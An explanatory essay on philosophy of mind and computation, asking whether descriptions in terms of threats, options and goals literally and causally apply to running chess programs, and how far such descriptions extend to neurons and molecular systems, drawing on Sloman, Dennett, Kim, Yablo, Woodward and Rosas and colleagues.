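# Options, Threats and Goals: When Intentional Descriptions Apply to Software, Neurons and Molecules

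## What is claimed when a program is said to have options, threats and goals?

An intentional description describes a system in terms of what it represents, wants, considers or tries to do. In philosophy, a state is intentional when it is about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. This sense of the word has little to do with doing things on purpose. People often describe one another in intentional terms, and they describe software this way too, especially chess programs. A commentator will say that a program has seen the threat to its king, looked at two defences and given up on winning the pawn, but nobody says such things about the transistors in the computer that runs it.

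Philosophers disagree about what makes the commentator's remarks apt, if anything does. They also disagree about how simple a system can be and still be aptly described in this way. Some neuroscientists write that a neuron decides, and some biologists use similar words for bacteria and even for networks of molecules inside a cell. Judging whether those remarks resemble the commentator's requires first knowing what the commentator is claiming.

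A chess program is playing Black. White has just moved a rook to an open file, and unless Black prevents it, the rook will give checkmate on the back rank next move. After a second, the program advances the pawn in front of its king, which gives the king a square to escape to.

An electronic engineer could describe that second as a very long list of voltages, high or low at each point in the circuit at each clock tick, with each entry following from the last by the laws of electronics. A programmer would describe the same second on the same machine in terms of a table with sixty-four entries that records which piece is on each square, a routine that lists the legal moves, and another that scores each resulting position. The commentator, describing that second too, says that the program saw the mate coming, considered its replies and made room for the king.

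The engineer has given a physical description, using only the concepts of physics, chemistry and mathematics. The commentator has given an intentional one. The programmer's account lies between the two because it uses concepts that are not part of physics, such as a table or a legal move, but does not mention seeing or wanting.

"Program" can mean the text, a file of instructions that may sit on a disk for years without doing anything, or the process that goes on while a computer executes those instructions. The commentator's remarks are about the process. The term "virtual machine" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean an abstract specification, which can no more cause something than a number can, or a running instance of that specification. Here, a running virtual machine is an active program made of interacting abstract parts such as boards, lists and plans. The term, which may go back to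 early "virtual memory" systems, does not indicate whether the machine is real.

Implementation is the relation between a running virtual machine and the physical parts whose activity makes it run. The parts of the virtual machine seldom correspond one-to-one with physical parts. Memory-management software moves data between physical stores while the program runs, so the transistors that hold the black king's position now may hold part of an email a moment later, even though the board in the program is still the same board.

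The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named three ways of predicting what a system such as a chess program will do. From the physical stance, one predicts its behavior using its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed. For example, one expects the "new game" button to start a new game, whatever happens inside. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and expects it to do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. An opponent who expects the program to stop a checkmate because it wants to avoid losing has taken the intentional stance. Dennett's critics have pressed him for decades on whether the success of such a prediction makes the beliefs and desires real.

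### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Aaron Sloman, who took up artificial intelligence around 1970, has spent most of his career on the idea that descriptions like the commentator's can be simply true of running programs. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) argued that a programmed computer may hold representations of itself, its actions, possible futures and reasons for choosing, and "can therefore sometimes contain purposes which generate behaviour". He contrasted such computers with clocks, typewriters, steam engines and computers without programs, which he said cannot support a notion of purpose.

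Sloman also argued in the same chapter that a computer's physical make-up does not settle which processes go on in it, since a program can run on computers with quite different components and one computer can run quite different programs. He concluded too quickly that "reductionism is refuted". The portability of programs shows that a kind of process need not depend on one kind of hardware, but a reductionist can accept this and still hold that each particular run is nothing more than the physical events in it.

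Elsewhere the book is more cautious than its slogans. Sloman wanted philosophers to study the mismatch between complicated everyday concepts, such as *goal*, *decide* and *believe*, and the models AI researchers were building, partly to counteract exaggerated claims. In the preface he wrote that whether to treat robots like people is ultimately an ethical question, not a factual one.

Sloman developed the idea over the following decades. Sloman (1998) connected the engineer's notion of implementation with the philosopher's notion of supervenience, the relation in which one set of facts cannot change unless another set changes too. In *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003), Sloman and Chrisley proposed to clarify the concept of consciousness by designing and building virtual machines that capture various features of it. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) called the resulting position "virtual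 machine functionalism" and credited Sloman with a leading role in it. In *Virtual Machines in Philosophy, Engineering & Biology*, Sloman (2008) also considered the concept of a virtual machine a key to understanding some of the major products of evolution, including animal minds.

*Virtual Machines and the Metaphysics of Science* (Sloman, 2009), a conference talk given in Nottingham, discusses the chess program most fully. After the opponent moves, the program takes in information about the board and builds internal structures that represent the pieces and the relations between them, including threats, opportunities and possible traps. It uses those structures in trying to achieve its goals. While it searches for a move, it builds further structures that represent positions that do not exist yet and mostly never will. The program treats these positions as options, in the sense that it evaluates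 them in order to choose.

According to Sloman, the structures refer to something because the program uses them in this way. He compares them with patterns in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to four simple rules about their neighbours. Patterns on the grid collide and change one another, but in the simple cases no part of the system uses a pattern to stand for anything else. The chess program does use its structures to stand for other things, and the programmer need not know what is going on at the time. Sloman calls the program's intentionality "relatively simple" because it has few kinds of goal and few preferences, and can perceive and do nothing outside chess.

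### Three things "applies" can mean

The claim that the intentional description applies to the chess program could mean that the description is useful, that it is literally true, or that it names a cause of what the program does. Each of these meanings needs different evidence.

Usefulness is the easiest to show. An opponent who expects Black to parry the mate will nearly always be right, even without knowing anything about the circuits. But a description can be useful without being true. Navigators have long found their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The complete list of voltages, on the other hand, is accurate, but no chess player could use it.

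Sloman addressed this point in a slide he added after another speaker at the conference asked whether such descriptions reflect objective facts or only what their users find convenient. He granted that a description's usefulness to a particular thinker is partly a fact about the thinker. But he suggested it could be an objective fact that a system must describe itself in virtual-machine terms to learn and control itself in certain ways. A game program that monitors its own play in order to improve might be such a system. This defence is of little help for the program in the example, since an ordinary chess program that does not monitor itself would not qualify.

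Sloman uses a different argument for literal truth, and here he disagrees with Dennett. Dennett had written that computer people let talk about virtual machines pass for the truth although it is "officially, just metaphorical". Sloman answers that software engineers working out what went wrong may be stating the literal truth when they say that a decision failed to take account of some information. He distinguishes disasters caused by a broken component from those that happen because the program misinterpreted information or never checked a condition. A chess program may lose because it never looked at a knight move, even though every transistor works, and new hardware would not help. The example shows that there is a fact about the program for the engineer to find. It leaves open whether "looked at" is the right verb for that fact, or whether the programmer's drier vocabulary would capture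 all of it.

The strongest of the three claims is that the description names a cause. In the Game of Life, a description can be useful and true but still miss the cause. Someone watching the screen may say that one pattern ran into another and broke it up, which correctly describes what appeared. But as Sloman points out, the patterns on the screen don't affect each other. The interaction takes place in the grid stored inside the computer, and it would continue if the screen were disconnected.

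If the voltages at one moment fix the voltages at the next, the program's threat seems to have nothing left to cause, and may be like the pattern on the screen. Sloman argued in 1998 that a virtual machine can have causal powers even when the physical machine beneath it has no causal gaps. He evidently did not consider the argument complete, because eleven years later he noted on his slides that they were still in a mess, especially on causation. Still, people usually have such causal powers in mind when they say that the program pushed the pawn *because* it saw the mate. The intentional stance's success in predicting the program's moves is evidence that the stance is useful, but it does not establish this causal claim.

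### The level claim and the capacity claim

Another ambiguity concerns the other half of the contrast, the refusal to say such things about transistors, neurons or molecules.

The claim may be that an intentional description is true of a running system but not of the parts that implement it. This is the level claim. For example, "saw the threat" may be true of a chess program but not of the transistors that run it. Sloman gives the example of the Game of Life, which can in principle carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so a large enough grid could run two chess programs against each other. That system would contain threats and options, even though its squares only ever obey Conway's four rules.

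The claim is only about the parts that implement a virtual machine. A chess program may contain a routine that looks for threats, and it could be right to say that this routine found one. But the routine is part of the running virtual machine, at the same level as the board and the list of moves. Sloman distinguishes the two kinds of part by what happens when each is removed. Games still run on a computer without its email program, but removing a lower layer, such as the operating system, stops everything that depends on it from working unless an equivalent layer replaces it.

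The capacity claim is the much stronger claim that no neuron or molecular system, considered in its own right, could meet the criteria for an intentional description.

The example of a jury shows that the capacity claim does not follow from the level claim. Only the jury as a whole can convict a defendant, because the law gives that power to the jurors together. So "convicts" describes the jury and not its members. But individual jurors can still weigh evidence and make up their minds, as they do in reaching a verdict.

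The two claims are easy to confuse in the case of computers, because both are true. A transistor in a logic circuit settles into one of two conditions depending on its input voltage, and nothing in it could stand for a future position. But we learn this by examining transistors, and it doesn't follow from the fact that they implement something else. A neuron is a living cell with thousands of inputs and its own chemistry, and someone who wants to deny that it has options or goals will have to examine neurons.

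In the 2009 talk, Sloman defines a physical machine as one whose operations can be fully described using the concepts of the physical sciences and mathematics. A virtual machine is one whose description needs further concepts. His examples of physical machines include levers, clocks, tornadoes, atoms, bacteria and brains. Since Sloman holds that minds are virtual machines that run on brains, a physical machine on his list may also have a virtual machine running on it. The list therefore doesn't rule out intentional descriptions of bacteria by definition, although it would be easy to read it that way and attribute the capacity claim to Sloman.

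Elsewhere in the talk Sloman leans the other way. He counts "many biological control systems" among the non-physical machines, and suggests that plants and animals may require virtual machines "at cellular levels", for example to control metabolism. He warns against expecting a sharp divide between systems that use virtual machines and those that do not. He asks, but does not answer, whether a homeostatic control loop, such as the one that keeps body temperature steady, is a virtual machine. He quotes at length from Steve Burbeck, whose ideas he found extraordinarily close to his own. Burbeck wrote that all organisms, down to single cells in pond water, survive by processing information about threats and opportunities.

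None of this commits Sloman to saying that a cell has options. In notes to the online edition of his book, he remarks that microbes show how a mechanism can have functions without rationality. By his definition, a spelling checker is also a virtual machine, though it has no options to weigh or threats to counter. A cell might need a virtual-machine description of its metabolism and still be no more like the chess program than the spelling checker is. The chess program has an intentional description because it contains structures that represent possible futures and uses them to choose between those futures. Sloman's definitions leave biologists to determine whether a cell contains anything that works this way.

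## Why is a description of the electronics not enough?

Sloman and Chrisley argued in their 2003 paper that even if the electronic engineer's list of voltages were complete and accurate, someone who had only that list would still be missing something true about the program.

"Options, Threats and Goals" gives the example of a chess program that defends its king whenever the king comes under threat. Anyone who watches enough games can state this generalisation and rely on it. It is not a law of physics, and it cannot follow from the laws of physics alone, because those laws have no terms for kings or threats. It also has a kind of exception that laws of physics do not have. If the program has a "teaching mode", in which it sometimes leaves its king exposed so that a beginner can find the winning move, one click suspends the generalisation, while the transistors obey the same laws as before.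 The same program can also run on a laptop or a phone, so the generalisation covers machines whose circuits have little in common.

Sloman and Chrisley conclude that no one can derive the program's behaviour in chess terms from physics without bridging laws, which are extra premises that link a term in one vocabulary to conditions stated in another. The laws of electronics alone would only let the engineer calculate later voltages from earlier ones. A bridging law might state that a certain pattern of voltages, in a computer set up in a certain way, amounts to registering a threat to the king. The engineer could then start from a threat, find the corresponding voltages, calculate the later voltages, and use another bridging law to conclude that "the program defends".

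Such laws would be very long. The same kind of state can exist in physically different forms (philosophers call this multiple realisation), and each form would need its own clause. Even the laws for one computer would need many clauses, because its memory manager keeps moving the board to different places in memory.

Sloman made a more practical version of the point in *Evolution the computer systems engineer designing minds* (2011). He wrote that someone who opens a computer and probes it with the best physical instruments will find no words or spelling errors, and that even the software's designers could not tell from the patterns of activity that it was running. That is too strong if it means that nobody could ever work it out. An engineer who knows how the processor stores data can read the memory and reconstruct the board, but that engineer already has some of the bridging laws.

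### Deriving the program from the physics

The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz disagreed in 1999, arguing that the structure of a virtual machine can be derived from the physical description by abstraction, with no bridging laws. For example, one could start with a physical description of what the computer would do under every possible input, then merge any physical states whose differences don't affect the later behaviour of interest. The result is a much smaller diagram of states and transitions, which, if all goes well, has the structure of the chess program.

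This seems right about structure, but the states in the diagram have no names. The machine would enter one of them when a rook lines up against an exposed king, and leave it once the king has an escape square. A chess player who studied the diagram would probably call that state a registered threat. The name adds something only if there is more to registering a threat than occupying that place in the diagram, and we can't determine by abstraction whether there is.

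Scheutz's later work is closer to Sloman and Chrisley than the 1999 dissent might suggest. Scheutz (2014), in *Virtual Machines*, proposed a formal account of how one machine implements another that does not require the kinds of thing in the implemented machine to reduce to those in the underlying machine.

### Physics has no word for "neuron" either

Sloman lists "threat", "defence" and "plan" among the concepts that physics cannot define, along with "poverty", "crime" and "election". He says he takes this as obvious because defending it would take too long. The claim is plausible, but it shows less about chess programs than it may seem to.

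A receptor is a molecule that responds when another molecule binds to it, and whose response affects what the cell does. Proteins of very different shapes count as receptors because of their role in the cell. "Receptor" is therefore a functional word, as are "signal" and, at least in part, "neuron". Physics defines none of these words, so a textbook account of one neuron signalling to another is not a physical description in the strict sense. Still, nobody concludes from such an account that a receptor has plans.

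In *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, Pollock (2005) argued that even principles about lightning can't be derived from the fundamental laws of physics without bridging laws, because one must first know which physical processes underlie lightning. Lightning has no goals or representations, so the need for bridging laws can't be what makes the description of the chess program intentional. Pollock concluded only that the existence of virtual machines "shows something about logic, not about metaphysics".

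The argument is equally weak against neurons. Physics has no concept of an option, but it doesn't follow that neurons, being physical, have no options. The computer is physical too, so the same reasoning would imply that the chess program has no options. The fact that "option" can't be defined in physical terms shows that the two vocabularies are distinct, but not which things the words in each apply to.

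### Kim's exclusion argument

A reductionist can accept all this and return to the worry that the voltages leave the threat nothing to cause.

The American philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument about minds. His target was nonreductive physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical although mental properties are not themselves physical properties. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct the version that Kim published in 2005. With the chess program in place of a mind, its main premises are these:

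- *Irreducibility.* Registering a threat is not the same property as any physical property, such as having a certain pattern of voltages.
- *Supervenience.* Whenever the program registers a threat, the computer has some physical property that guarantees it. Anything else with that physical property would be registering the threat too.
- *Closure.* If a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
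- *Causal efficacy.* Registering a threat sometimes causes something.
- *Exclusion.* An event cannot have two sufficient causes at the same time unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination, as when two bullets reach a heart together.

Kim argues that these cannot all be true. Suppose that registering the threat causes the program to choose the pawn move. By Supervenience, the choice depends on a pattern of voltages that guarantees it. Kim holds that something can cause the choice only by causing that pattern, so registering the threat must cause the pattern.

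But registering the threat also depends on an earlier pattern of voltages. These earlier voltages guarantee that the threat is registered, and registering it is supposed to be enough to bring about the later voltages. Kim infers that the earlier voltages are enough to bring about the later ones too. The later voltages then have two sufficient causes, which are different by Irreducibility. The earlier voltages could not have occurred without the threat being registered, whereas either of the two bullets could have arrived without the other. So Exclusion allows only one cause here. In Kim's presentation, Closure then implies that this cause is the earlier voltages rather than the registering of the threat.

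Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out that this version of the argument reaches a contradiction before it uses Closure. The contradiction follows almost entirely from Exclusion and the claims about supervenience. In *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*, Mendola (2022) concludes from the argument that if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical with physical ones.

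Kim's argument also assumes that an event is an object's having a property at a time, so an object's having two different properties counts as two events. His opponent can reply that only one event occurred inside the computer, and that it was both a registering of a threat and a pattern of voltages, just as one walk across a field can be both a stroll and a trespass. There would then be no second event to compete with it as a cause. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that Kim's assumption about events might by itself imply that nonreductive physicalism is false, in which case he has assumed what he set out to prove.

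The one-event reply allows the event to have an effect, but it doesn't show that the event had this effect *because* it was a registering of a threat. Pollock also doubts that anyone could have evidence for such one-by-one identities. He compares the view to saying that every alpha particle is a perturbation in an ether, although no particular kind of perturbation makes something an alpha particle. Scientists normally support an identification by showing that it explains the thing's properties, and this one would explain nothing.

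### Sloman on whole mechanisms

In his reply, Sloman draws the picture that makes Kim's conclusion look inevitable, and argues that it is a bad picture even of an ordinary computer. The picture shows a row of physical states, each causing the next, with a single arrow leading up from each to a mental state. No arrows lead down or across from the mental states, so they have no effects.

In a real computer, changes in the program and changes in the circuits differ in size and timing. Parts of the program share physical components, and which components each part uses keeps changing. A program may add or delete a list of moves, which changes the state of millions of switches but leaves the structure of the hardware unchanged.

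So Sloman thinks philosophers have looked at the wrong kind of dependence. The temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules, and the position of a rock's centre of mass depends on the masses and positions of its parts. In both cases, a property depends on other properties. But a running program and its hardware are both mechanisms, with parts that affect one another, and Sloman calls the program's dependence on the hardware "mechanism supervenience".

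He also explains how the program's parts could have effects. Engineers build circuits that enforce constraints. For example, four devices can be wired so that whenever A is in state X and B is in state Y, C must be in Y and D in X. A change in the first pair then forces a change in the second, just as pushing down one end of a lever raises the other. Many layers of such constraints let a pattern in one part of a computer control patterns elsewhere, including what appears on the screen. Sloman (1998), in *Supervenience and Implementation*, had already remarked that nobody finds this mysterious in compilers or text editors, because people know how to build them.

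This is a clear improvement as an account of computers, but it does not defeat Kim's argument, which does not require each part of the program to have its own part of the hardware. Kim can consider the physical state of the entire machine, including the memory manager's records, over however many clock ticks the choice takes. If that state guarantees the state of the program, his argument still applies. A threat still has a physical basis, although the shifting mappings make that basis enormous and hard to specify.

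Sloman's stronger objection is that some true statements about what a program *would* have done have no translation into the language of electronic engineering. An example is "If the rook had been on a blocked file, the program would have gone after White's loose pawn." Two well-known replies to Kim develop this idea.

### The pigeon and the shade of red

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. When she pecks at a scarlet target, "because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since she would also have pecked at crimson. "Because it was coloured" would be wrong, since she ignores blue. Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. He uses this idea in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations* to defend mental causes against the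 threat from lower-level states.

The exact voltages in the chess computer are like the scarlet in Yablo's example. Countless other voltage patterns would have led to the same pawn move, as long as the program still registered the threat. On Yablo's view, the threat is therefore the better candidate for the cause.

The claim about the voltages may still be true. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober thought that requiring proportionality goes too far. Suppose that setting a dial to 3 makes a gauge read 6, and so does setting it to 22. It would be odd to deny that setting the dial to 3 caused the reading merely because another setting would have done the same. James Woodward describes their objection in *Proportionality* (2021) and agrees with it. He treats proportionality as a matter of degree. "Scarlet caused the peck" is true but omits something, whereas "colour caused the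 peck" implies a dependence that doesn't exist. On this view, the voltages in the chess program are still a cause, and the threat is also a cause and a more informative one.

Yablo also thought that a physical property is a specific way of having the mental property it underlies, as scarlet is a specific way of being red. *Crimson brain, red mind* disputes this comparison, partly because no property can be a specific form of more than one such general property. This might matter for the chess computer, whose total physical state would have to be a specific way of registering a threat and also a specific way of storing an unread email. The objection doesn't refute the idea of proportional causes, but it undermines Yablo's explanation of why the mind and the brain never compete as causes.

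### Moving the transistors and removing the threat

Woodward bases his account of causation on intervention. Very roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second by any other route, would change the second. This suggests an experiment on the chess program. The program is playing Black, the rook has just arrived on the open file, and the program always searches the same number of moves ahead.

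| Change made before the program replies | Effect on the hardware | Does the program represent the threat? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the stored board to a different part of memory | A great many voltages change | Yes | Pawn move that frees the king |
| Run the same program on another make of computer | Every component is different | Yes | Pawn move that frees the king |
| Edit the stored board so that the rook is on a blocked file | A few voltages change at first | No | Capture of White's loose pawn |
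| Lift the rook off the wooden board but leave the stored board alone | No change | Yes, wrongly | Pawn move that frees the king |

The program makes the same move after a huge physical change that preserves the represented threat, but a different move after a tiny physical change that removes it. The last row shows that the move depends on the threat the program represents, whether or not the rook is really there.

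Voltages still matter, because editing the stored board changes the program's move by changing voltages. The comparison shows that the voltage differences that affect the move are the ones that change what the program has registered about the position.

Critics of Woodward's account objected that a good experiment changes one thing and holds the other possible causes fixed, but nobody can remove the represented threat while holding every voltage fixed. If the test requires this, the threat automatically fails it, as does every other property that depends on a lower level without being identical to it. Woodward's *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022) rejects the requirement. On his view, an intervention on the threat also changes the voltages, and this does not make it a faulty intervention. His *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) had already argued that properties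 of this kind can have effects.

The experiment's result may not hold for the many real chess programs that search until a clock runs out. On a faster computer, such a program looks further ahead and may find a better move than the pawn push. The second row of the table would then be wrong, even though the program still represents the same threat.

A more serious limit is that the experiment doesn't show that the cause of the move deserves an intentional description. It supports the claim that something at the level of the program causes the move, but a programmer could describe the third row without the word "threat", by saying that editing the table raised a score from -900 to 40.

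### What Kim can still answer

Kim could reply that the experiment shows that the move depends on the threat, but not what *produces* the move, and he might say that only the physical processes do that. This reply depends largely on whether causation is more than the kind of dependence that experiments reveal. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object that Kim's notion of causation seems to differ from the one used in science and everyday talk. His argument is also hard to limit to software. Switching a transistor depends on electrons in much the way that registering a threat depends on transistors, and the firing of a neuron depends on the movement of ions. If only the bottom level produces anything, then neurons produce nothing either, and the argument gives no reason to prefer a neuron to a program as a cause.

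Another reply accepts Woodward's approach and uses it against him. It objects that because the threat and the voltages always change together, the experiment can't show that the threat caused the result. The philosopher Alexander Gebharter formalized this objection using causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables and arrows with rules connecting them to probabilities. He argued that the theory of these networks vindicates Kim. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) defends the other side against this challenge. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) present what they consider the strongest version of the argument and propose a way to overcome it in principle. If their solution requires the lower level to leave some chance about what happens at the upper level, as the title suggests, it is little help with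 a chess program, because the voltages in a working digital computer completely determine whether the program has registered a threat.

Kim's best answer in this case may be to give up Irreducibility. He did not think every mental property resists reduction. Closer To Truth's *Kim's Supervenience* quotes his view that conscious feelings resist it because they are "not functionally definable". Registering a threat looks much easier to define by function. It is the state that attacks on the king cause and that leads the program to defend. The engineer finds whatever plays this role in the computer, and Kim can say that registering the threat *is* that physical state. It then has all of that state's effects, and there are not two causes to compete.

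Sloman's shifting mappings create a difficulty for Kim. The physical state that plays the role at move 20 may be in a different part of memory from the one that plays it at move 21. Kim can say that each state is the threat on its own occasion, which preserves the threat's causal power. But then the generalisation "the program defends whenever it registers a threat" covers a long series of different physical properties, and what unites them is the role that Sloman and Chrisley described, so Kim no longer has a physical explanation of the generalisation.

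### Levels that predict themselves

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical test for whether a system has a software-like level. Its simplest example is a computer that executes the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

They compare a detailed process, X, with a coarser one, Z, that groups some of the states of X together. Z has *informational closure* if someone who knows its past can predict its future as well as someone who knows the whole past of X. In symbols,

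I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

A toy chess program illustrates this. On each turn, it records whether it has registered a threat, using memory bank A or B, which the memory manager picks at random. If there is a threat, the program deals with it, so the next turn begins without one. Otherwise, the opponent has a one-in-three chance of creating one. X has four states because it includes the memory bank, while Z has only two, threat and no threat. Knowing which bank is in use doesn't improve any prediction about threats, so Z has informational closure.

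If bank B is damaged, the program may fail to deal with half of the threats it stores there. In that case, the chance of a threat on the next turn is still zero after a threat in bank A, but one in two after a threat in bank B. Someone who knows only that there is a threat can at best estimate the chance as one in four. The hardware fault now affects how the program plays, so an engineer who knows which bank holds the threat can predict the next turn better, and closure fails.

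Z has *causal closure* when two models that predict it match. The first model groups the possible past histories of Z so that histories in the same group give the same predictions. Computer scientists call this model an epsilon-machine. The second groups the histories of X instead, again by what they predict about Z. In the undamaged program, both models have two states. In the damaged program, the second model has three, because it has to distinguish a threat in bank A from a threat in bank B. Rosas and colleagues prove that Z has causal closure exactly when it has informational closure.

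*Computational closure* is a weaker condition. It requires that grouping states in the epsilon-machine of X gives the epsilon-machine of Z. Rosas and colleagues describe a machine with inputs a, b and c, where a and b move it around within a cluster of small states and c moves it to the next cluster. Treating each cluster as one state, and relabelling a and b as 0 and c as 1, gives a simpler machine that stays where it is on 0 and moves to the next state on 1. For groupings of the kind in the toy program, causal closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse does not hold, because a grouping can fit the underlying machine and still be too coarse to include every difference that matters.

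This gives Scheutz's idea of abstraction a precise form. Another of the paper's theorems connects closed levels with groupings in which all the states in a group have the same chance of moving into any given other group. Algorithms can search for such groupings without anyone knowing in advance that the machine plays chess. The search would return a set of numbered states, and a chess player would still have to recognise one of them as a threat.

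A process can have causal closure without being thought, or even interesting software. Random noise that accompanies another process has causal closure, because knowing about the other process doesn't help to predict the noise. Rosas and colleagues respond that the epsilon-machine of pure noise has only one state, so it computes nothing. But many things compute something in this sense without having options or goals, such as the deterministic automata in their framework, which are the kind that run lifts and traffic lights.

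Closure does not refute Kim either, because the detailed level is also closed and his Exclusion premise says that two levels cannot both supply a sufficient cause. Rosas and colleagues define the cause of an event as the smallest set of distinctions that make a difference to it, which is close to Yablo's proportionality. The theorems give no new argument for this conception of causation to anyone who rejects it.

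*Emergence* (2025), which covers emergence from physics to sociology, adopts the definitions of all three kinds of closure and uses them to discuss how scientists study systems with several levels. As an example of causal closure, it notes that changing a computer's code controls its hardware, whatever the individual electrons are doing.

Applying them to living cells will be harder than applying them to a toy program. The case studies by Rosas and colleagues are models, including cellular automata and artificial neural networks, where the researcher can see every state. They warn that causal closure guarantees what would happen under an intervention only when the detailed description is complete. A recording from a few hundred neurons leaves out most of the brain. If it appeared to contain a closed level, that would show how well the level predicts itself given those measurements. Researchers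 would still have to intervene on the neurons to find out what causes what.

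## Are intentional descriptions facts about a system or an observer's choice?

Dennett's theory of intentional systems is the best-known account of what would make it correct to say that a state of a chess program registers a threat. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He sets no further condition, so a chess program that meets this one has beliefs in the full sense of the word, whatever goes on inside it.

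The predictions need not be exact. Dennett remarks that the intentional stance usually eliminates only about ninety percent of an opponent's legal moves. If the opponent has forty legal moves, a few seconds' thought narrows them to about four, which is far better than guessing.

Dennett does not count a lectern as an intentional system, even though its behavior fits an intentional description. Someone could say that it wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the way to do so. But everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, so the talk of beliefs adds no predictive power.

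Dennett also imagined a Martian that doesn't need the intentional stance because it can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. He thought the Martian would still be missing something objective. Suppose a woman phones her husband and asks him to bring home some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and a man will get out with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction through an immense calculation and cannot see how the human did it. In a passage that *The intentional stance* quotes, Dennett explains that such patterns persist despite physical disturbances that might as well be random. The husband can take another road or buy another bottle, and the prediction still comes true.

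### Patterns in noise

It was harder to say what sort of thing the Martian is missing. In 1987 Dennett sketched a consensus he saw emerging among philosophers, on which "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", a line Fodor and Lepore quote in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*. This consensus sounds like the view that beliefs are a useful fiction.

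In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended what he called a mild realism. He had often compared beliefs to centres of gravity. One critic objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another that they are real. Dennett thought it more fruitful to ask what makes a centre of gravity better than an equally well-defined but worthless point, such as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost.

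Dennett's answer begins with six pictures, which he calls frames. A computer printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black squares. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". The computer added noise by printing some dots in the wrong colour. In the cleanest frame the squares are obvious, and in the noisiest nobody can see them.

Sending a frame to a friend as a "bit map", which gives the colour of every dot, takes 900 bits. A shorter message might give the rule for the bar code pattern and list the exceptions. Dennett borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description.

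The number of bits saved depends on the noise. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 900 dots, so a plain list of exceptions uses ten bits for each. Claude Shannon's formula for information gives the length of the best possible code.

| Frame | Dots in the wrong colour | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,250 | 730 |
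| E | 33% | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 4,500 | 900 |

The method Dennett describes, a plain list, saves space only for frame D. A better code also saves space for A, B, C and E, so the pattern in those frames is real by his definition too. The pattern is gone from F, even though the same program printed that frame. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse ran a similar test with six increasingly noisy checkerboards, which Geometry Matters reproduces. Each picture took up 65 KB before compression and, from least to most noisy, 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB after it.

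A pattern exists regardless of who is looking, but noticing it depends on the observer. If frame B is converted into hexadecimal digits, human readers can no longer see the squares, although the data are the same. Chess experts can reproduce a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random.

Dennett then applies the idea to a chess program running on a Game of Life grid. Such a machine might need around 10 trillion cells, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen three kilometres across. Conway's rule predicts every cell perfectly, but using it to find the next move means computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realises that the grid is playing chess can guess the move in moments. The guess is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break it, but it takes far less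 computation.

A compressed frame lets the receiver restore every dot, but nobody can restore the cells of the grid from "rook takes queen", which leaves out nearly everything. Dennett allows for this, since people often want only an inexact copy that keeps the part they care about. But then their interests determine what counts as noise, and brevity alone can't tell us which description is good, since "something will happen" is shorter still. Martínez and a co-author give a more formal criterion based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other data. This makes compression precise, but someone still has to specify which data to compress.

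Dennett accepts that observers have some choice. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a frame. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both can get rich. Dennett thinks the same could happen when they interpret a person, Ella. They may agree about most of what she believes and wants but disagree about what she will do in some important case. Each wins some of these bets, and neither can use his losses to improve his theory. Dennett holds that both patterns are then real, that the observer can choose between them, and that there may be no deeper fact about what Ella really believes.

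### What an engineer can settle

Sloman's example of the engineer who says that a decision failed to take account of some information bears on the case of Jones and Brown. Suppose that a chess program does not take an undefended pawn. One commentator says that it saw the trap behind the pawn, and another says that it never considered the capture. The two predict its play about equally well. The engineer reads the log and finds that the program discarded the capture before examining any reply, so the commentator who said it saw the trap was wrong.

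Dennett would say that the engineer has left the intentional stance for the design stance. That is true, but it doesn't explain why evidence from the design stance should not count. Dennett also describes two people who agree exactly on what a device will do but interpret it as two different computing machines, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says that the question of which machine it really is has no answer, but most engineers would answer it by looking up what the designers intended.

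That answer works for errors only in systems that had designers, so it doesn't help with a neuron. But the claim that the program never examined the capture is about what the running program did, so it would be just as true if nobody had intended anything. Sloman's case for literal truth is therefore stronger for omissions than for mistakes.

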